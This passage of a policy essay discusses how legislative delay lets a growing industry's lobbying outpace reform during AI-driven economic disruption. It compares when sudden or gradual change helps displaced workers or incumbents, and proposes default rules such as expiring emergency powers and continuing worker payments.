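Delay could widen this gap. Suppose an industry's revenue doubles every year and its lobbying budget grows at the same rate. If the public takes a year to recognise a crisis and legislators take another three to respond, the industry will be spending 16 times as much on lobbying when they vote. If legislators vote one year after the crisis begins, it will be spending twice as much. Real delays vary at least this widely. Congress passed its main pandemic relief law two weeks after the president declared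 a national emergency, while the European Union took more than four years to adopt its data protection law and two more to apply it.

This calculation illustrates the danger but isn't evidence of it, because the result follows from the growth rate and delays we chose. A simulation could add detail, such as companies weakening a law after it passes, but someone would still have to guess how strong that effect was. A company with 16 times the money also doesn't have 16 times the influence, and it can provoke opposition if it spends too openly.

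### When speed would help each side

| | Could help displaced workers if | Could help incumbents if |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden disruption | Losses cross class and party lines, an election is near, and a workable plan exists | A few officials decide quickly, share prices recover before jobs do, and aid is temporary |
| Gradual disruption | Taxes, training and competition law keep pace, and workers organise while employers still need them | Losses stay scattered, and early winners use their profits to block later reforms |

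Speed probably matters less than how much leverage workers have when the disruption starts. A strong union could use a slow transition to negotiate shorter hours or a share of the profits. A scattered workforce might do better in a sudden emergency that politicians couldn't ignore, but it would have few ways to defend what it won.

Governments can improve the odds without knowing how fast AI will advance, by deciding now what happens if legislators later do nothing. Emergency powers could expire unless a large majority renewed them, and payments to displaced workers could continue until legislators voted to end them. By contrast, the expanded American child benefit during the pandemic had a fixed end date, so its opponents didn't need to win a vote to end it.
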